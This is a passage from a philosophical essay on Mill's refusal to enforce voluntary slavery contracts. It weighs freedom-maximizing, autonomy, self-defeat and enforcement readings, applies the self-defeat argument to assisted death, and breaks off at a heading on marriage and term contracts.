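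Even slavery for life is not always a clear case. Frank Lovett, in a chapter of *Mill's On Liberty* (2009), edited by Ten, takes Mill to understand freedom as the absence of interference by other people. A kindly master might interfere with his slave very little, so Lovett argues that someone who would otherwise face a truly dismal life might gain freedom by selling himself. Suppose he would have 3 units of freedom a year in a country full of bandits and petty officials, and 4 under his master. Over forty years he would have 160 units as a slave, compared with 120 as a free man. The reading then gives the courts no reason to set the contract aside.

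Lovett thinks this result shows that Mill had the wrong idea of freedom. He prefers an older one, on which a person is free when nobody has arbitrary power over him. A kindly master still has that power, so this view counts his slave as having no freedom, however gently he is treated. That deals well with the kindly master, but it doesn't help with the labourer. The example already counted the labourer's seven years of servitude as no freedom, and he still ended up with more freedom overall.

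Lovett also points out that people can lose a great deal of freedom in small steps. Someone has children, buys a large house, takes a demanding job to pay for it and then buys cars to get there. Each decision is reasonable, but together they may leave him with no more freedom from interference than a slave has. Feinberg had suggested that the law might keep people from falling below some minimum of freedom. Lovett answers that officials would then have to check every new mortgage or job against the person's existing commitments. People are far more likely to lose their freedom gradually than in a single sale, but Mill would have hated the supervision needed to prevent it.

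The overworked father can't stop being a parent, but he can undo much of the rest by selling the house or resigning from the job. A slave can undo nothing, which is a good reason for treating the two differently. But this reason concerns only whether the father has a way out, and he might have one and still be as busy and constrained as any slave. Someone who defends the ban as preserving the most freedom could count the power to leave as a very large amount of freedom in itself, but they would then be choosing the number to get the right answer.

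### Trading freedom for other things

Even if all these measurement problems were solved, Ten would still object, because he doubts that Mill cares whether people end up with less freedom. Ten notes that Mill lets people give up some of their freedom whenever they make a contract, and never requires them to gain more freedom in return. Freedom is not the only thing worth having, and people often accept less of it, on balance, in return for income or comfort. Nothing in Mill suggests that he would forbid this.

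A sailor might sign on for a three-year voyage because it pays well. He has 2 units of freedom a year at sea, where he would have had 10 on land, and he spends his wages on better food and a better bed, which make him happier but no freer. His lifetime total of freedom is therefore 24 units lower. On the freedom-maximizing reading, that loss is a reason to stop him, but Mill would very likely disagree.

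A defender of the reading could allow the voyage on the grounds that 24 units are too few to justify the trouble of interfering. But the man of forty gets something for his freedom too, and a hospital is worth much more than good dinners. Once other goods can make up for a loss of freedom, the defender has to explain why nothing can make up for losing all of it. Ten answers that slavery differs from the voyage because the slave gives up his freedom completely and permanently, though Ten's own solution depends on what happens when the slave later wants to leave. Totality and permanence increase the amount of freedom the slave loses, but on Ten's account they matter in their own right. This fits Mill's text better, since Mill describes a man who gives up "any future use" of his liberty and doesn't compare him with people who give up a lot of it.

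### Autonomy in place of freedom

Several writers agree that the ban protects something in the seller's later life, but they think it protects autonomy rather than the amount of freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as the capacity to be one's own person and to live by reasons and motives that are not the product of manipulation or other distorting forces. Appealing to autonomy avoids the need to count options, but it makes the contented slave more of a problem, because he may think for himself and sincerely approve of his life.

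Fuchs denies that Mill gave up utilitarianism and came to treat autonomy as the greatest good in itself. On his interpretation, Mill connects autonomy with utility conceptually and implicitly uses the idea of autonomy in at least three senses. Fuchs thinks this reading makes Mill a consistent utilitarian and explains all his exceptions to the general ban on paternalism, including his rejection of slavery contracts.

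This kind of account can plausibly say that the contented slave lacks part of well-being, however cheerful he feels, because running one's own life is part of well-being. But other parts of his well-being can outweigh that loss, and a utilitarian also has to count everyone else's. The man of forty might enjoy his service, and his hospital might save hundreds of patients. To keep the ban, the utilitarian would probably have to argue that a firm rule against self-sale does more good than judging each sale separately. That argument is respectable, but it makes the ban depend on how such sales usually turn out.

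Counting autonomy as part of well-being also allows some hard paternalism, since a utilitarian has to accept, as Dworkin argued, coercion that does more good than harm. Fewer paternalistic laws will be justified, because the loss of autonomy counts as a harm. Some still might be, particularly those that take away a little autonomy now and protect much more of it later.

David Brink, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Mill's moral and political philosophy, focuses on people's capacity to deliberate. He thinks Mill values certain liberties because people need them to exercise this capacity, and exercising it is a large part of their happiness. The same reason counts against letting people do things that would permanently undermine its exercise. Brink calls interference that prevents this "autonomy-enhancing", and says Mill never directly settles which other exceptions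 there are to his ban on paternalism.

This explains why the seller's choice can be free and informed but still not protected. The explanation works less well for a slave whose master makes him steward of an estate. The steward may spend his days weighing difficult decisions, while a free man on an assembly line deliberates about very little. The steward can't decide to leave or to live differently, and Brink could say that these decisions matter most. But Brink would then be objecting to the steward's lack of authority over his own life, since the steward's capacity to deliberate may be unimpaired.

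Brink's argument could also apply to boxing, dangerous drugs and perhaps climbing high mountains, all of which can destroy the capacity that makes choice valuable. Ten considers a similar argument, that the state may stop people from destroying the powers they need for self-development, and gives Mill's reply that a person may care enough about what he is doing to accept the risk. Brink can partly agree by limiting his exception to acts that are certain to destroy that capacity, which would include slavery, by its terms, but not boxing. This would still allow hard paternalism, but only within narrow bounds.

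Sneddon distinguishes more sharply between shallow and deep autonomy. People show shallow autonomy when they act on a desire that they also want to have. For example, someone who wants a cup of coffee, and is content to want it, shows shallow autonomy by drinking it. Deep autonomy is self-rule, which involves asking whether one's desires are worth having and what values one should live by, and then directing one's life accordingly.

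A person can have either kind of autonomy without the other. A patient who lets a doctor make all his treatment decisions gives up shallow autonomy there, but may do so as part of a plan for his life, which good health will help him carry out. The coffee drinker may have made a shallowly autonomous choice without ever considering whether coffee should have a place in his life. Someone who buys something on impulse because of an advertisement, and wishes he didn't want it, shows neither kind. Sneddon thinks deep autonomy matters more when the two conflict, so the law may limit a single choice to protect a person's right to rule himself.

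Sneddon's argument against slavery is about justice, not about weighing a lifetime of self-rule against one choice. Normal adults have the right to direct their own lives because they have the mental capacities for it, and those capacities depend on the structure of their brains. A man who sells himself still has the same brain and capacities. He is trying to change his moral status without changing anything that gives him that status, so a law that recognized the sale would treat equals unequally.

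The contented slave is therefore no difficulty for Sneddon, since a person's right to respect depends on his capacities and not on whether he wants it. He points out that freeing a dying slave is deeply respectful, even though freedom can do the slave almost no practical good. The amount of freedom gained could hardly explain this. Whether the labourer's contract is acceptable would depend on its terms. He could let an employer direct his work for seven years, as the patient lets the doctor direct his treatment, but he could not become the employer's property even for a week.

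The weak point in Sneddon's argument is the claim that nothing relevant changes when a man sells himself. People often change their rights by agreeing to something, without any change in their brains. A patient who consents to an operation gives the surgeon permission to cut him, and a man who sells a painting gives up the right to take it home. Sneddon needs to show that agreement can transfer these lesser rights but never the right to direct one's life. He says that this right rests on capacities and not on desire, but the patient's right to refuse surgery presumably does too. The man of forty may also have thought for years about how to live and decided on this sacrifice, in which case his sale is an act of deep autonomy as well as shallow. Mill could not have used Sneddon's argument because, like Locke's, it appeals to a right that doesn't rest on utility.

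Sneddon also lets hard paternalism in. He defends stop signs, seat belts, helmets and fluoride because they protect health, and poor health closes off kinds of life a person might have planned for. He doesn't ask whether the driver has thought carefully about the belt and decided against it, though by his own account such a driver would be exercising deep autonomy. He is more permissive about death. Richard Doerflinger had used the ban on self-sale to argue against assisted suicide, and Sneddon rejects the comparison because a person who dies loses the capacity for self-rule along with the right to it.

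## Assisted death: can freedom be used to end freedom?

In *Assisted Suicide*, Doerflinger (1993) writes that freely taking one's own life, like freely selling oneself into slavery, is "the ultimate self-contradiction of freedom". Doerflinger worked for the US Catholic bishops and opposed proposals to let doctors help patients kill themselves. His remark is close to Mill's line that the principle of freedom does not require society to leave anyone "free not to be free". Archard (1990) borrowed that phrase for the title of *Freedom Not to be Free*, an article on the slavery contract. If Mill's line shows that nobody may use freedom to end freedom, it ought to cover death as well as slavery, since the dead have no freedom either.

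The self-defeat reading of the line has at least three forms. On the logical form, a freedom to be unfree is a contradiction, like a square circle. On the purposive form, society respects people's choices so that they can go on directing their lives, and this reason does not apply to a choice that would stop them from doing so. On the scope form, a right to act freely does not include a legal power to give that right away.

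### Free on Monday, unfree from Tuesday

A man can't be both free and unfree in the same respect at the same time, but he can be free on Monday to do something that makes him unfree from Tuesday onwards. Mill adds that "it is not freedom" to be allowed to alienate one's freedom. That doesn't follow just because the man has no freedom left afterwards. Someone who spends his last shilling is still using his own money, even though he then has none left.

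Roman law recognized self-sale into slavery. Ellerman quotes Justinian's law code, under which a free person over twenty could become a slave by letting himself be sold to share the price. If self-sale were a contradiction, there would have been nothing for Roman law to recognize or for English courts to declare void.

A defender could say that freedom belongs to a life as a whole, so a life that ends in slavery was never a free one. But this doesn't show that the seller was unfree before he became a slave, and it would make every prison sentence a reason to deny that the prisoner had ever been free. Mill probably didn't mean the line as a point of logic. He says that the principle of freedom cannot "require" this freedom, which is a claim about what the principle gives people reason to allow, and he has just been discussing the purpose of letting people choose.

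### When the reason runs out

The purposive form of the argument relies on the reason for granting a freedom. If a college gives a student money so that she can continue her studies, that purpose gives it no reason to let her spend the money on leaving. Similarly, if society lets a man decide what to do with his life so that he can keep running it himself, that purpose gives society no reason to let him hand his life to a master.

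This argument concerns which choices deserve respect and doesn't require adding up amounts of freedom, so it doesn't imply that the state should force a labourer to emigrate because he would end up freer. It also explains why a good price makes no difference. The man of forty may get a hospital in exchange for his freedom, but the hospital doesn't help him direct his own life.

One gap in the argument is that Mill gives more than one reason for respecting choices, and some still apply when others don't. The man of forty still knows better than a judge whether he could bear to live under someone's orders, and his choice is still some evidence that he could.

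The other gap is that the lack of a reason to leave someone alone is not itself a reason to interfere with him. Under the liberty principle, those who want to coerce an adult have to justify it. If they argue that slavery would be bad for him, they have switched to hard paternalism, and if they argue that he would have more freedom without it, they have switched to the freedom-maximizing reading.

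This second gap matters less if the state only refuses to enforce the contract. A court needs a reason to help one party enforce an agreement against the other, and usually the reason is that both parties chose the agreement. If that reason no longer holds, the court may refuse to enforce the agreement, but it would need a further reason to have the parties arrested. The purposive form therefore fits Mill's proposal for slavery contracts quite well, but it gives much weaker support to a prohibition, which is what opponents of assisted death want.

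### Liberties and legal powers

The scope form depends on the legal distinction between a liberty and a power. A person has a liberty to do something when he has no duty not to do it. For example, he is at liberty to sing in his own kitchen if he has no duty to keep quiet. A legal power is the ability to change people's rights and duties, as people do when they marry, make wills or sell houses.

Someone can have a liberty without a power, or the reverse. A voter may vote all his life exactly as his employer tells him, but he cannot transfer his vote to the employer, and if he votes differently next year the employer has no claim against him. He has the liberty to obey but no power to bind himself to obey. A shop assistant may be in the opposite position. If he gives credit to a customer who doesn't know that his employer has forbidden it, the employer may have to honour the deal.

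On the scope form, a man is at liberty to serve another person for the rest of his life, but he has no legal power to make himself that person's slave. This fits Mill's wording in the slavery passage, where he writes of limiting a man's "power" of disposing of his lot in life. Pérez Salazar quotes a similar remark from the *Principles of Political Economy*, where Mill says it is not for the public good that people should have "the power of binding themselves" by some promises.

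But the distinction doesn't explain why the law should withhold the power. Mill wants people to have many legal powers, since adults who could not make binding agreements would have far less control over their lives. Someone who says a person's right over himself stops just short of self-sale has to explain why it stops there. Mill, unlike Locke, has to show that people do better without the power to sell themselves.

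Mill's views on property suggest one way of doing this. According to Pérez Salazar, Mill regarded property as something that society creates and may limit when it does more harm than good. He would have let people bequeath whatever they owned but limited how much anyone could inherit. He also included slaves among the things in which "no proprietary rights ought to exist at all". On this view, the man of forty cannot sell himself because there is no right for a buyer to acquire. The restriction falls on the buyer, as a limit on inheritance falls on the heir, and looks less like a judgement about what is good for the seller.

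This is an attractive version of the scope form, but Mill wrote the remark about slavery in general, and the slavery of his time was almost entirely forced. As Pérez Salazar points out, people became slaves because they were kidnapped in Africa or born to enslaved mothers, and the law did not allow a free person to sell himself. Mill's reasons for condemning that institution don't automatically apply to a slave who volunteered. He would need a further reason why nobody should own even a willing slave, and it would have to come from the purpose of freedom, the slave's good, or the force a master may later use on a slave who wants to leave.

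### A patient who asks to die

Suppose a competent patient with three months to live asks her doctor for a lethal drug. In assisted suicide she takes the drug herself, and in euthanasia the doctor administers it. The logical form of Mill's argument doesn't work here, just as it didn't with slavery, because she can be alive and free one day and dead the next without contradiction.

The scope form doesn't settle the matter either. The patient uses a legal power if her consent releases the doctor from a duty not to kill her, as consent to an operation releases a surgeon from a duty not to cut her. Many states refuse to grant this power. But they can't justify this with the reason that Mill's view of property suggested for refusing self-sale, because the doctor acquires no right over the patient. If she withdraws her consent, he has to stop.

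Mill's rule would apply more directly to a contract to die. A patient might agree in January to let someone kill her in June, in return for a payment to her family, and change her mind by May. No court that followed Mill would hold her to the agreement. Safranek (1998), in *Autonomy and Assisted Suicide*, writes that Mill favoured the "legal proscription" of voluntary slavery, and uses this as a precedent against assisted suicide. But Mill said courts should treat the slavery contract as void, and the nearest equivalent is to treat a promise to die as void. Courts can do that and still let a doctor help a patient who wants to die today.

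The purposive form of the argument is more promising for opponents of assisted death. Safranek argues that defending assisted suicide in the name of autonomy is self-undermining, because the act destroys the autonomy that is supposed to justify it. But an act can use up the thing that justified it and still be justified. For example, a man who uses the last of his petrol to drive home still had a good reason to make the trip.

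Safranek also concedes that when others stop a rational adult from doing something, they override that person's autonomy at that moment, even if the person makes more autonomous choices later as a result. This weakens his case, because it means that prohibiting assisted suicide causes the same kind of loss as the act itself. Someone who cares about autonomy has to decide which loss is worse, and cannot settle this just by pointing out that assisted suicide destroys autonomy.

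### The slave and the corpse

In a 1989 article that Sneddon quotes, Doerflinger says that society must sometimes limit particular choices "to safeguard freedom itself", and he gives the ban on selling oneself into slavery as an example. He also considers the reply that a slave has to live with very little freedom, while someone who kills himself is not around to suffer the loss. Doerflinger answers that this reply makes a slave worse off than a corpse, which implies that limited freedom is worse than "no freedom whatsoever". He thinks this is inconsistent in people who claim to value choice.

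If freedom comes in amounts, he has the order right. A slave left with even one unit of freedom a year has more than a dead man. But the same arithmetic makes most assisted deaths look trivial, so an opponent of assisted death can't want to rely on it. Suppose the patient with three months left is bedridden and has 2 units of freedom a year. By dying now she loses half a unit. The man of forty lost 400 by selling himself, so by this measure his choice was eight hundred times worse than hers.

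It also seems odd to score a dead person's freedom as zero, because people don't think of the dead as unfree in the way that prisoners are. A slave still has wishes, which his master can overrule for years, whereas the dead have none.

This reply doesn't show that a person loses no freedom by dying. A man murdered in his sleep has no later wishes either, yet the murderer has taken away his future choices. But the murderer acted against his victim's will, while the doctor acts at the patient's request, and nobody is forcing her to do anything once she is dead.

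Brock (1992) points out that the patient keeps the right to change her mind in euthanasia as well as in assisted suicide, even though in euthanasia the doctor performs the final act. This is an important safeguard, but it doesn't distinguish death from slavery, because people can draw back from any irreversible act until they do it. A man whose slavery begins on Tuesday can tear up the contract on Monday night. The difference is that the slave may later want his freedom back and be unable to get it.

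The patient might have changed her mind if she had lived. Daniel Callahan, a founder of the Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute, emphasizes this in *Reason, Self-determination, and Physician-Assisted Suicide* (2002), where he writes that suffering varies from person to person and is "always in principle reversible", whereas the doctor's act is not. That is a good reason to make sure that a patient's decision is sound. But the worry is about mistakes, so it belongs to the soft-paternalist reading and doesn't depend on the claim that ending one's freedom is self-defeating.

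### Is freedom what the argument is about?

Doerflinger's comparison also considers only freedom. A patient may prefer death to another three months of pain without thinking that death will make her freer. Velleman, in *A Right of Self-Termination?*, describes a principle that would support her choice, that a person has a right to make his life shorter in order to make it better. Anyone who accepts this principle respects the patient's choice for the sake of her good. Mill allows for this in his passage when he calls a person's choice evidence of what is desirable to him. On this view, her death defeats the purpose of letting her choose only if it is bad for her. Velleman rejects this defence of assisted suicide, though he takes no position on whether assisted suicide should be legal.

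Patients who refuse treatment also pose a problem for the comparison with slavery. Doerflinger accepts that nobody has to do everything possible to prolong life. Yet a patient who refuses a ventilator may lose all her freedom as surely as one who takes a lethal drug. Kamm, a philosopher who has written on the right to choose death, discusses an intermediate case in which a doctor gives a patient morphine to relieve her pain and the morphine kills her. Kamm counts this as killing, although the doctor did not intend the patient's death. If it is wrong to use one's freedom to end one's freedom, then a patient who knows the risk and agrees to it needs a justification in all three cases.

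Doerflinger draws the line at actively destroying life, which suggests that he is really defending the value of life. He comes close to saying so when he writes that "the real issue here is not personal freedom" and that life is the precondition of every other good. He also says that he can't ethically sell himself into slavery because his life is not property he owns: "My life is me". That idea could support a serious case against both practices. But Mill, who makes the individual sovereign over himself, could not easily accept it, and it doesn't depend on freedom defeating itself.

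Doerflinger's and Safranek's arguments are stronger when they question the limits that supporters of assisted death propose. Safranek argues that if autonomy is what matters, a competent person of twenty has as much right to help in dying as a person of eighty, whether or not either is ill. Doerflinger quotes another critic, John Conley, who observes that people rush to save a nephew on a ledge after a broken romance but approve when a grandmother decides to die. A supporter who wants to help only the terminally ill can't rely on choice alone and must also make some judgment about which lives are worth continuing.

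The purposive form can explain the difference between the nephew and the grandmother only by counting the time each has left, which it was supposed to avoid. The nephew has perhaps fifty years in which to direct his life, so society has a strong reason not to let him jump, while the grandmother may have only weeks. But a paralysed man of thirty may also have decades in which he could make his own decisions, and on this account his wish to die would count for no more than the nephew's. Taken strictly, the account would not support the grandmother's choice either, because her choice ends whatever self-direction she has left. An exception for her would require saying that a few weeks are too little to matter.

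### What the doctor gains

Callahan's comparison with slavery is about power. In a 1992 essay that Sneddon quotes, he says society outlawed slavery because it is fundamentally wrong "for one person to give over his life and fate to another", whatever good may come of it. Sneddon complains that Callahan does little more than assert this.

A patient who asks for assisted death does not obviously give her life and fate over to anyone. A master can keep deciding what his slave does, for his own purposes, whereas the doctor gets permission to do one thing the patient has asked for and has no say over the rest of her life. Callahan considers a similar reply, that the doctor gets his power to show mercy and not to subjugate anyone. He answers that the motive is irrelevant, because absolute power corrupts even people who begin with kind intentions. This is a fair answer to someone who relies on the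 doctor's kindness. But if doctors could act only at the patient's request, a cruel doctor would get no more authority over her than a kind one.

Callahan could deny that the law can guarantee this. He argues that nobody can know how often doctors break the rules, because consultations are private. He also argues that doctors who believe some suffering makes life not worth living will find it hard to refuse to end the lives of patients who cannot ask. Doerflinger adds that once society approves of assisted death, sick and elderly people will feel pressure to choose it. He notes that in 1992 Californians over 65 voted 64 to 36 per cent against a proposal to legalize it, compared with 54 to 46 per cent among all voters. The vote shows that older people were warier of the proposal, but not that they would have come under pressure.

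Mill would have had to take these objections seriously, because they concern harm to other people and he counted the pressure of opinion as a form of coercion. Whether they are right depends on how doctors and families behave where assisted death is legal. If the objections are right, they would justify safeguards, or even a ban if the safeguards failed. But a law might fail in these ways without any patient having used her freedom to end her freedom.

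### Accepting the replies

A defender of the purposive form can accept that death differs from slavery if he describes the purpose more carefully. Doerflinger and Safranek treat self-direction as something that should continue. But people often value things conditionally. Someone who thinks every child should have enough to eat need not think people should have more children. Similarly, one can think a person should direct his own life for as long as he has one, without thinking he has to stay alive. Sneddon, who cares more about self-rule than about single choices, also says that a right to shape one's life does not include a duty to go on living it.

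On this conditional version, selling oneself defeats the purpose of free choice because somebody else will direct the seller's remaining years, but dying does not, because it leaves no years to direct. Mill gives this version some support when he objects that the slave is afterwards "in a position" which his continuing choice no longer supports, since a dead man is not in any position. But Mill also complains that the seller "foregoes any future use" of his liberty, which is equally true of a suicide.

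The conditional version still differs from the enforcement reading, under which nothing is wrong if a slave never wants to leave. Under the conditional version, something is wrong even then, because his master has the final say over his life even if they never disagree.

Sedation is a harder test. A dying patient in severe pain may ask her doctors to keep her unconscious until she dies. If she lives another ten days, she makes no decisions during that time. It seems to follow that sedation defeats the purpose of free choice but a lethal injection does not, which can't be right. A defender could reply that nobody else is running her life during those ten days, since the doctors are only following her instructions.

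That is a good reply, but it changes the purpose again. Losing self-direction now matters only when someone else gains lasting authority over the person who loses it. This brings the purposive form close to Lovett's idea of freedom as the absence of arbitrary power. The defender can still explain why a contented slave has used his freedom badly and why courts should not recognize the sale. But he can no longer say that nobody may use freedom to end freedom, because a patient who asks to die does that without putting herself under anyone's command.

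## The slave who changes his mind: is enforcement the harm?

A master's authority over a willing slave makes little practical difference until the slave refuses an order. Ten builds his defence of Mill around that refusal. A man has sold himself into slavery for life. After a few years he detests his condition and regrets the sale, the work is damaging his health, and he stops obeying. The master asks a court to enforce the contract. If the court agrees, it will not only permit the harm but help the master continue it by threatening the slave with penalties.

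Ten thinks the slave who changes his mind falls between two clearer cases. A boxer agrees to a match and still agrees when the punch lands, so Mill would leave both fighters alone. Someone beaten by a stranger in the street never agreed to it, so the state may protect him. The slave agreed at first but no longer does. Ten suggests that Mill may have counted at least some harms of this sort as harm to another person against his will. If so, a court would refuse to enforce the contract to stop the master from harming the slave, which the liberty principle allows. The refusal would not be paternalistic, because the court would not be protecting the slave from his own decision.

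This is why a faultless tribunal could certify that the man of forty chose freely and still not settle the matter. The master will need the court's help only if the man later becomes unwilling, and the certificate won't make him willing again.

Ten suggests only that Mill may have had the enforcement argument in mind. Mill never mentions a slave who rebels, and he seems concerned with the seller's own good. The argument is more convincing as a defence of Mill's conclusion than as an account of how he reached it.

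### What the master would be asking for

Feinberg asks why anybody would need a slavery contract. Someone who wants to serve as a penance, or to learn humility, can do so without one. The contract adds nothing if he never wants to leave, and he is better off without it if he does. A master who has paid nothing has no investment to protect. Feinberg thinks the contract's only point would be to protect a master who has paid in advance, perhaps by giving ten million dollars to a charity the slave chose, if the slave then runs away.

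He also describes what the protection would involve. The police might hunt for the slave, or let the master's men do so, and bring him back in irons. The state might prosecute people who encouraged him to escape, helped him, or refused to say where he was, and the master could sue them. Feinberg calls this a "demoralizing public spectacle" and says it would trample on the interests of many third parties. A neighbour who never signed the contract could go to prison for giving the runaway a bed for the night. This harm to third parties is a reason to refuse enforcement even if the slave deserves no sympathy.

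### Slavery by the year

If the trouble lies in forcing an unwilling person to serve for the rest of his life, a milder contract might be acceptable. Ten agrees, and would enforce a "slavery" contract that came up for renewal often and limited what the master could demand without the slave's consent at the time. The slave would still give up some freedom, as anyone who makes a contract does, but he could regularly choose to stop.

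For example, a man might agree each January to let a master decide his work, meals and hours of sleep for the year, but not to let the master beat or sell him. If he changed his mind in March, a court could hold him to the agreement until December. Riley thinks Mill similarly wanted employment contracts to end automatically after a suitable period, when the parties could renegotiate them.

Ten doesn't say how frequent the intervals should be, or what enforcing such a contract would involve. Sending the police after a man with nine months left to serve would be nearly as ugly as sending them after a slave for life. A court could make him pay compensation instead, which would usually hurt him less, unless he owed so much that he had to work for the master anyway. Mill's letter to Henry George also counts against Ten, since the labour contracts Mill condemned in it ran only for a fixed term.

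Ten's argument also leaves people free to live as slaves for life, provided the law does not compel them. They still cannot give a buyer a legal guarantee that they will stay. On this reading, the court withholds the guarantee because honouring it would mean forcing the seller to stay against his will, not because it thinks he has judged his own interests badly.

### Other people who change their minds

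The main difficulty is that courts compel unwilling people all the time. Sidgwick, in *The Elements of Politics*, held that an individualistic system would defeat its own aims if it let people contract themselves into slavery. But he also saw that any binding contract reduces a person's freedom when the time comes to perform it. *Contract & the Problem of Fickle People* (2018) gives the everyday example of someone who has promised to pick up a friend and so can no longer spend the afternoon reading, even if she later decides that reading would be a better use of it. If a change of mind were enough to make enforcement wrong, hardly any contract would be worth signing.

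Suppose a baker sells her shop and agrees not to open another in the same town for five years. A year later she regrets it and opens a new bakery across the road. A court that orders her to close coerces someone who no longer consents, just as it would if it ordered the slave back to work.

Ten answers that harm to others only makes interference permissible, and that the state must still weigh the advantages and disadvantages. The baker has lost one trade in one town for a few years. If the court lets her reopen, the buyer may lose the customers he paid for, and other people will be less willing to buy shops. If the court sends the slave back, he will lose his freedom, and perhaps his health, for the rest of his life. Releasing him may cost the master a lot of money, but few other people depend on being able to buy slaves.

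Riley gives a fuller account of the harm to the master. He reads Mill as saying that someone who breaks a contract harms the other party by disappointing expectations that the contract raised. Society therefore has the authority to enforce contracts, though enforcement doesn't always do more good than harm. Two parties have a right to release each other from an agreement that concerns only them, but neither has a right to leave without the other's consent. Society may still let one of them go if holding her to the contract would hurt her more than it helped everyone else. A master and slave could therefore end their arrangement whenever they both wished, but a slave whose master objected would depend on society's judgement about whether releasing him or holding him to the contract would do more harm.

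A judge who weighed each case separately could well decide for a gentle master who had spent everything he had on the hospital, if the slave wanted to leave only because he was bored. Ten therefore needs a general rule against enforcement, and has to argue that lifelong compulsion is nearly always so harmful that courts should not look for exceptions.

Riley reaches a general rule in another way. When a buyer acquires a slave, nobody can know whether the slave will later want to leave. If society recognizes the contract, it commits itself to enforcing it either way, and Riley thinks it then has no practical way to tell willing slaves from unwilling ones. It must therefore enforce such contracts permanently or not at all, and a society that values individuality must refuse to enforce them.

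A court could not rely on running away to tell unwilling slaves from willing ones. If it released every runaway, the contract would bind only people who were staying anyway. And some unwilling slaves could not run, because the master had locked them in, as the contract allowed. For lifelong slavery, then, the court does have to choose, as Riley says, between always enforcing the contract and never enforcing it. He also says that selling oneself is not a purely self-regarding act, because it challenges society's protection of everyone's equal liberty. This is less persuasive, since a man who serves a master for life and never involves a court has not challenged anyone else's liberty. Society becomes involved when the master asks it for help.

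### Did the slave agree to this too?

The master can also say that the slave consented to what he now complains about. The slave knew he might change his mind, and he took the money in return for a promise that this would make no difference. Feinberg discusses promises of this kind. Odysseus ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged to be untied. They were right to keep him tied, because by then the Sirens' song had overpowered his judgement. Nothing has overpowered the slave's judgement, but Feinberg's theory favours the earlier decision even when both are equally voluntary. The same person makes both decisions, and someone who could never bind himself would have less control over his life.

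If that is right, a master who insists on the contract does the slave no wrong, because the slave consented to it earlier. In that case, Ten has not found a harm against the slave's will of the kind that Mill would let the state prevent.

In *Paternalism, Freedom, Identity, and Commitment*, the philosopher Donald Regan (1983) revised an earlier essay on paternalism. He had proposed in that essay that a person may change so much that his later self counts, for moral purposes, as somebody else, which would remove this objection. His example is a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet and has a serious accident. If she then becomes someone who would never take such risks, Regan says that she is a different person in the relevant respect and that her reckless earlier self has harmed her. On this view, a law requiring helmets would prevent harm to others.

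Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Can you sell your future self into slavery?* applies the idea to slavery contracts. A person may be radically different in twenty years, so selling oneself for life risks enslaving another person who never agreed to it. The blog post would allow temporary slavery, because people remain close enough to their near-future selves. This gives the same result as Ten's renewable contract, but the post leaves open whether the argument works. Regan, too, wrote in 1983 that he had reached no general conclusions he was very confident in.

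### Ten's replies to Regan

Ten rejects the idea, although it would support his conclusion about slavery. One of his objections concerns punishment. Regan imagines a man who embezzles money and, at about the same time, commits an unrelated assault. A decade later he has become honest but is as violent as ever. Regan thinks it would be right to punish him for the assault but not for the embezzlement. Ten replies that we can describe this as one man who deserves punishment for one crime but not the other. If the honest man really is a new person, the state cannot imprison the violent man without also imprisoning the honest one.

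The motorcyclist has the same problem. She may have made promises that have nothing to do with riding without a helmet. If the state punishes her for riding without one, it may prevent her from keeping those promises, and so interfere with an innocent promise-maker who shares her body. This reply has less force against applying Regan's idea to slavery, because a court that refuses to enforce a contract doesn't punish anyone.

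Ten's other objection is that the worst injuries leave no later self to be harmed. A rider who dies instantly, or whose brain damage leaves her unable to form new values, never becomes a prudent person who regrets what she did. Terry Kogan, who adopted Regan's position, accepted that it gives the state no reason to prevent suicide, but Ten points out that the same reasoning applies to every risk of death.

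An invented example shows how strange this is. Suppose 100 riders without helmets crash. Forty die, forty survive with serious injuries and become cautious, and twenty escape serious injury. With helmets, ten would have died, fifty would have survived with serious injuries and become cautious, and forty would have escaped serious injury. Helmets would have saved thirty lives. But on Regan's view, the riders who die harm only themselves, while each cautious survivor is a new person whom somebody else has harmed. Helmets would have raised the number of people harmed by others from forty to fifty, which would count as a reason against requiring them.

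The same thing could happen with slavery. A master might treat a slave so brutally that the slave could no longer form values of his own. No later self would then emerge to object to the sale, so Regan's argument would protect this slave less than one who could still regret it.

Feinberg adds that the injured motorcyclist keeps her name, her marriage and her debts. She has become more careful, but in most other ways she is the same woman. He is not persuaded that even a completely reformed murderer is a new person, because people can repent only of what they themselves have done. If coming to hate his life at fifty made a slave a new person, it would release him from his mortgage as well as from his agreement to be a slave.

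### A promise that binds but should not be enforced

Feinberg's discussion of another example suggests a better answer to the master. Derek Parfit, whose work on personal identity Regan used, imagined a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit large estates. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants, revocable only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Years later he has lost his ideals and asks her to consent. Feinberg thinks her promise still binds her, because his change of heart is what it was meant to guard against. But he allows that she might rightly break it out of pity if keeping it would make her husband permanently miserable. She should then admit that she is breaking a real promise, rather than pretend that the man she made it to no longer exists.

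A court could similarly accept that the slave made a real promise and wronged the master by breaking it, and still refuse to force him back into slavery. The legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin, whom Bleeding Heart Libertarians quotes, argues that people may refuse to help with somebody else's immoral project without being paternalistic. She adds that this does not by itself justify refusing to enforce a contract, because respect for autonomy sometimes requires helping with things we disapprove of. The court still needs a strong reason, which is how terrible it would be to compel a man's obedience for the rest of his life. This version of the enforcement reading gives up the claim that the slave's earlier consent no longer counts, but keeps Ten's claim that the court is refusing to take part in a harm. It does not depend on the slave having been foolish to sell himself.

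### Slaves whose masters never need a court

Some masters would never ask a court to enforce the contract, so the court would have nothing to refuse. If such a master locks up or beats an unwilling slave to keep him, the law can still act, because a void contract is no defence. But a master may not need force. After twenty years on a remote estate, a slave may have no savings, no friends elsewhere and no trade that anyone else will pay for. He wants to leave and is legally free to, but he could not support himself anywhere else. Someone would have to give him money or work before he could go, and the enforcement reading provides no reason for the state to do that.

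Other slaves never come to object. If the man of forty is still content at eighty, Ten's argument gives the state no ground for complaint. This is easier to accept if he still thinks about the hospital and believes he made a good bargain. Another slave may be content because his master has isolated him for so long that he can no longer imagine a different life. He doesn't run away either, so the master never has to ask a court to bring him back. To treat the two men differently, the state would have to ask whether the second man's willingness is really his own, as a soft paternalist would.

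## Marriage and service for a term: how long may a promise bind?

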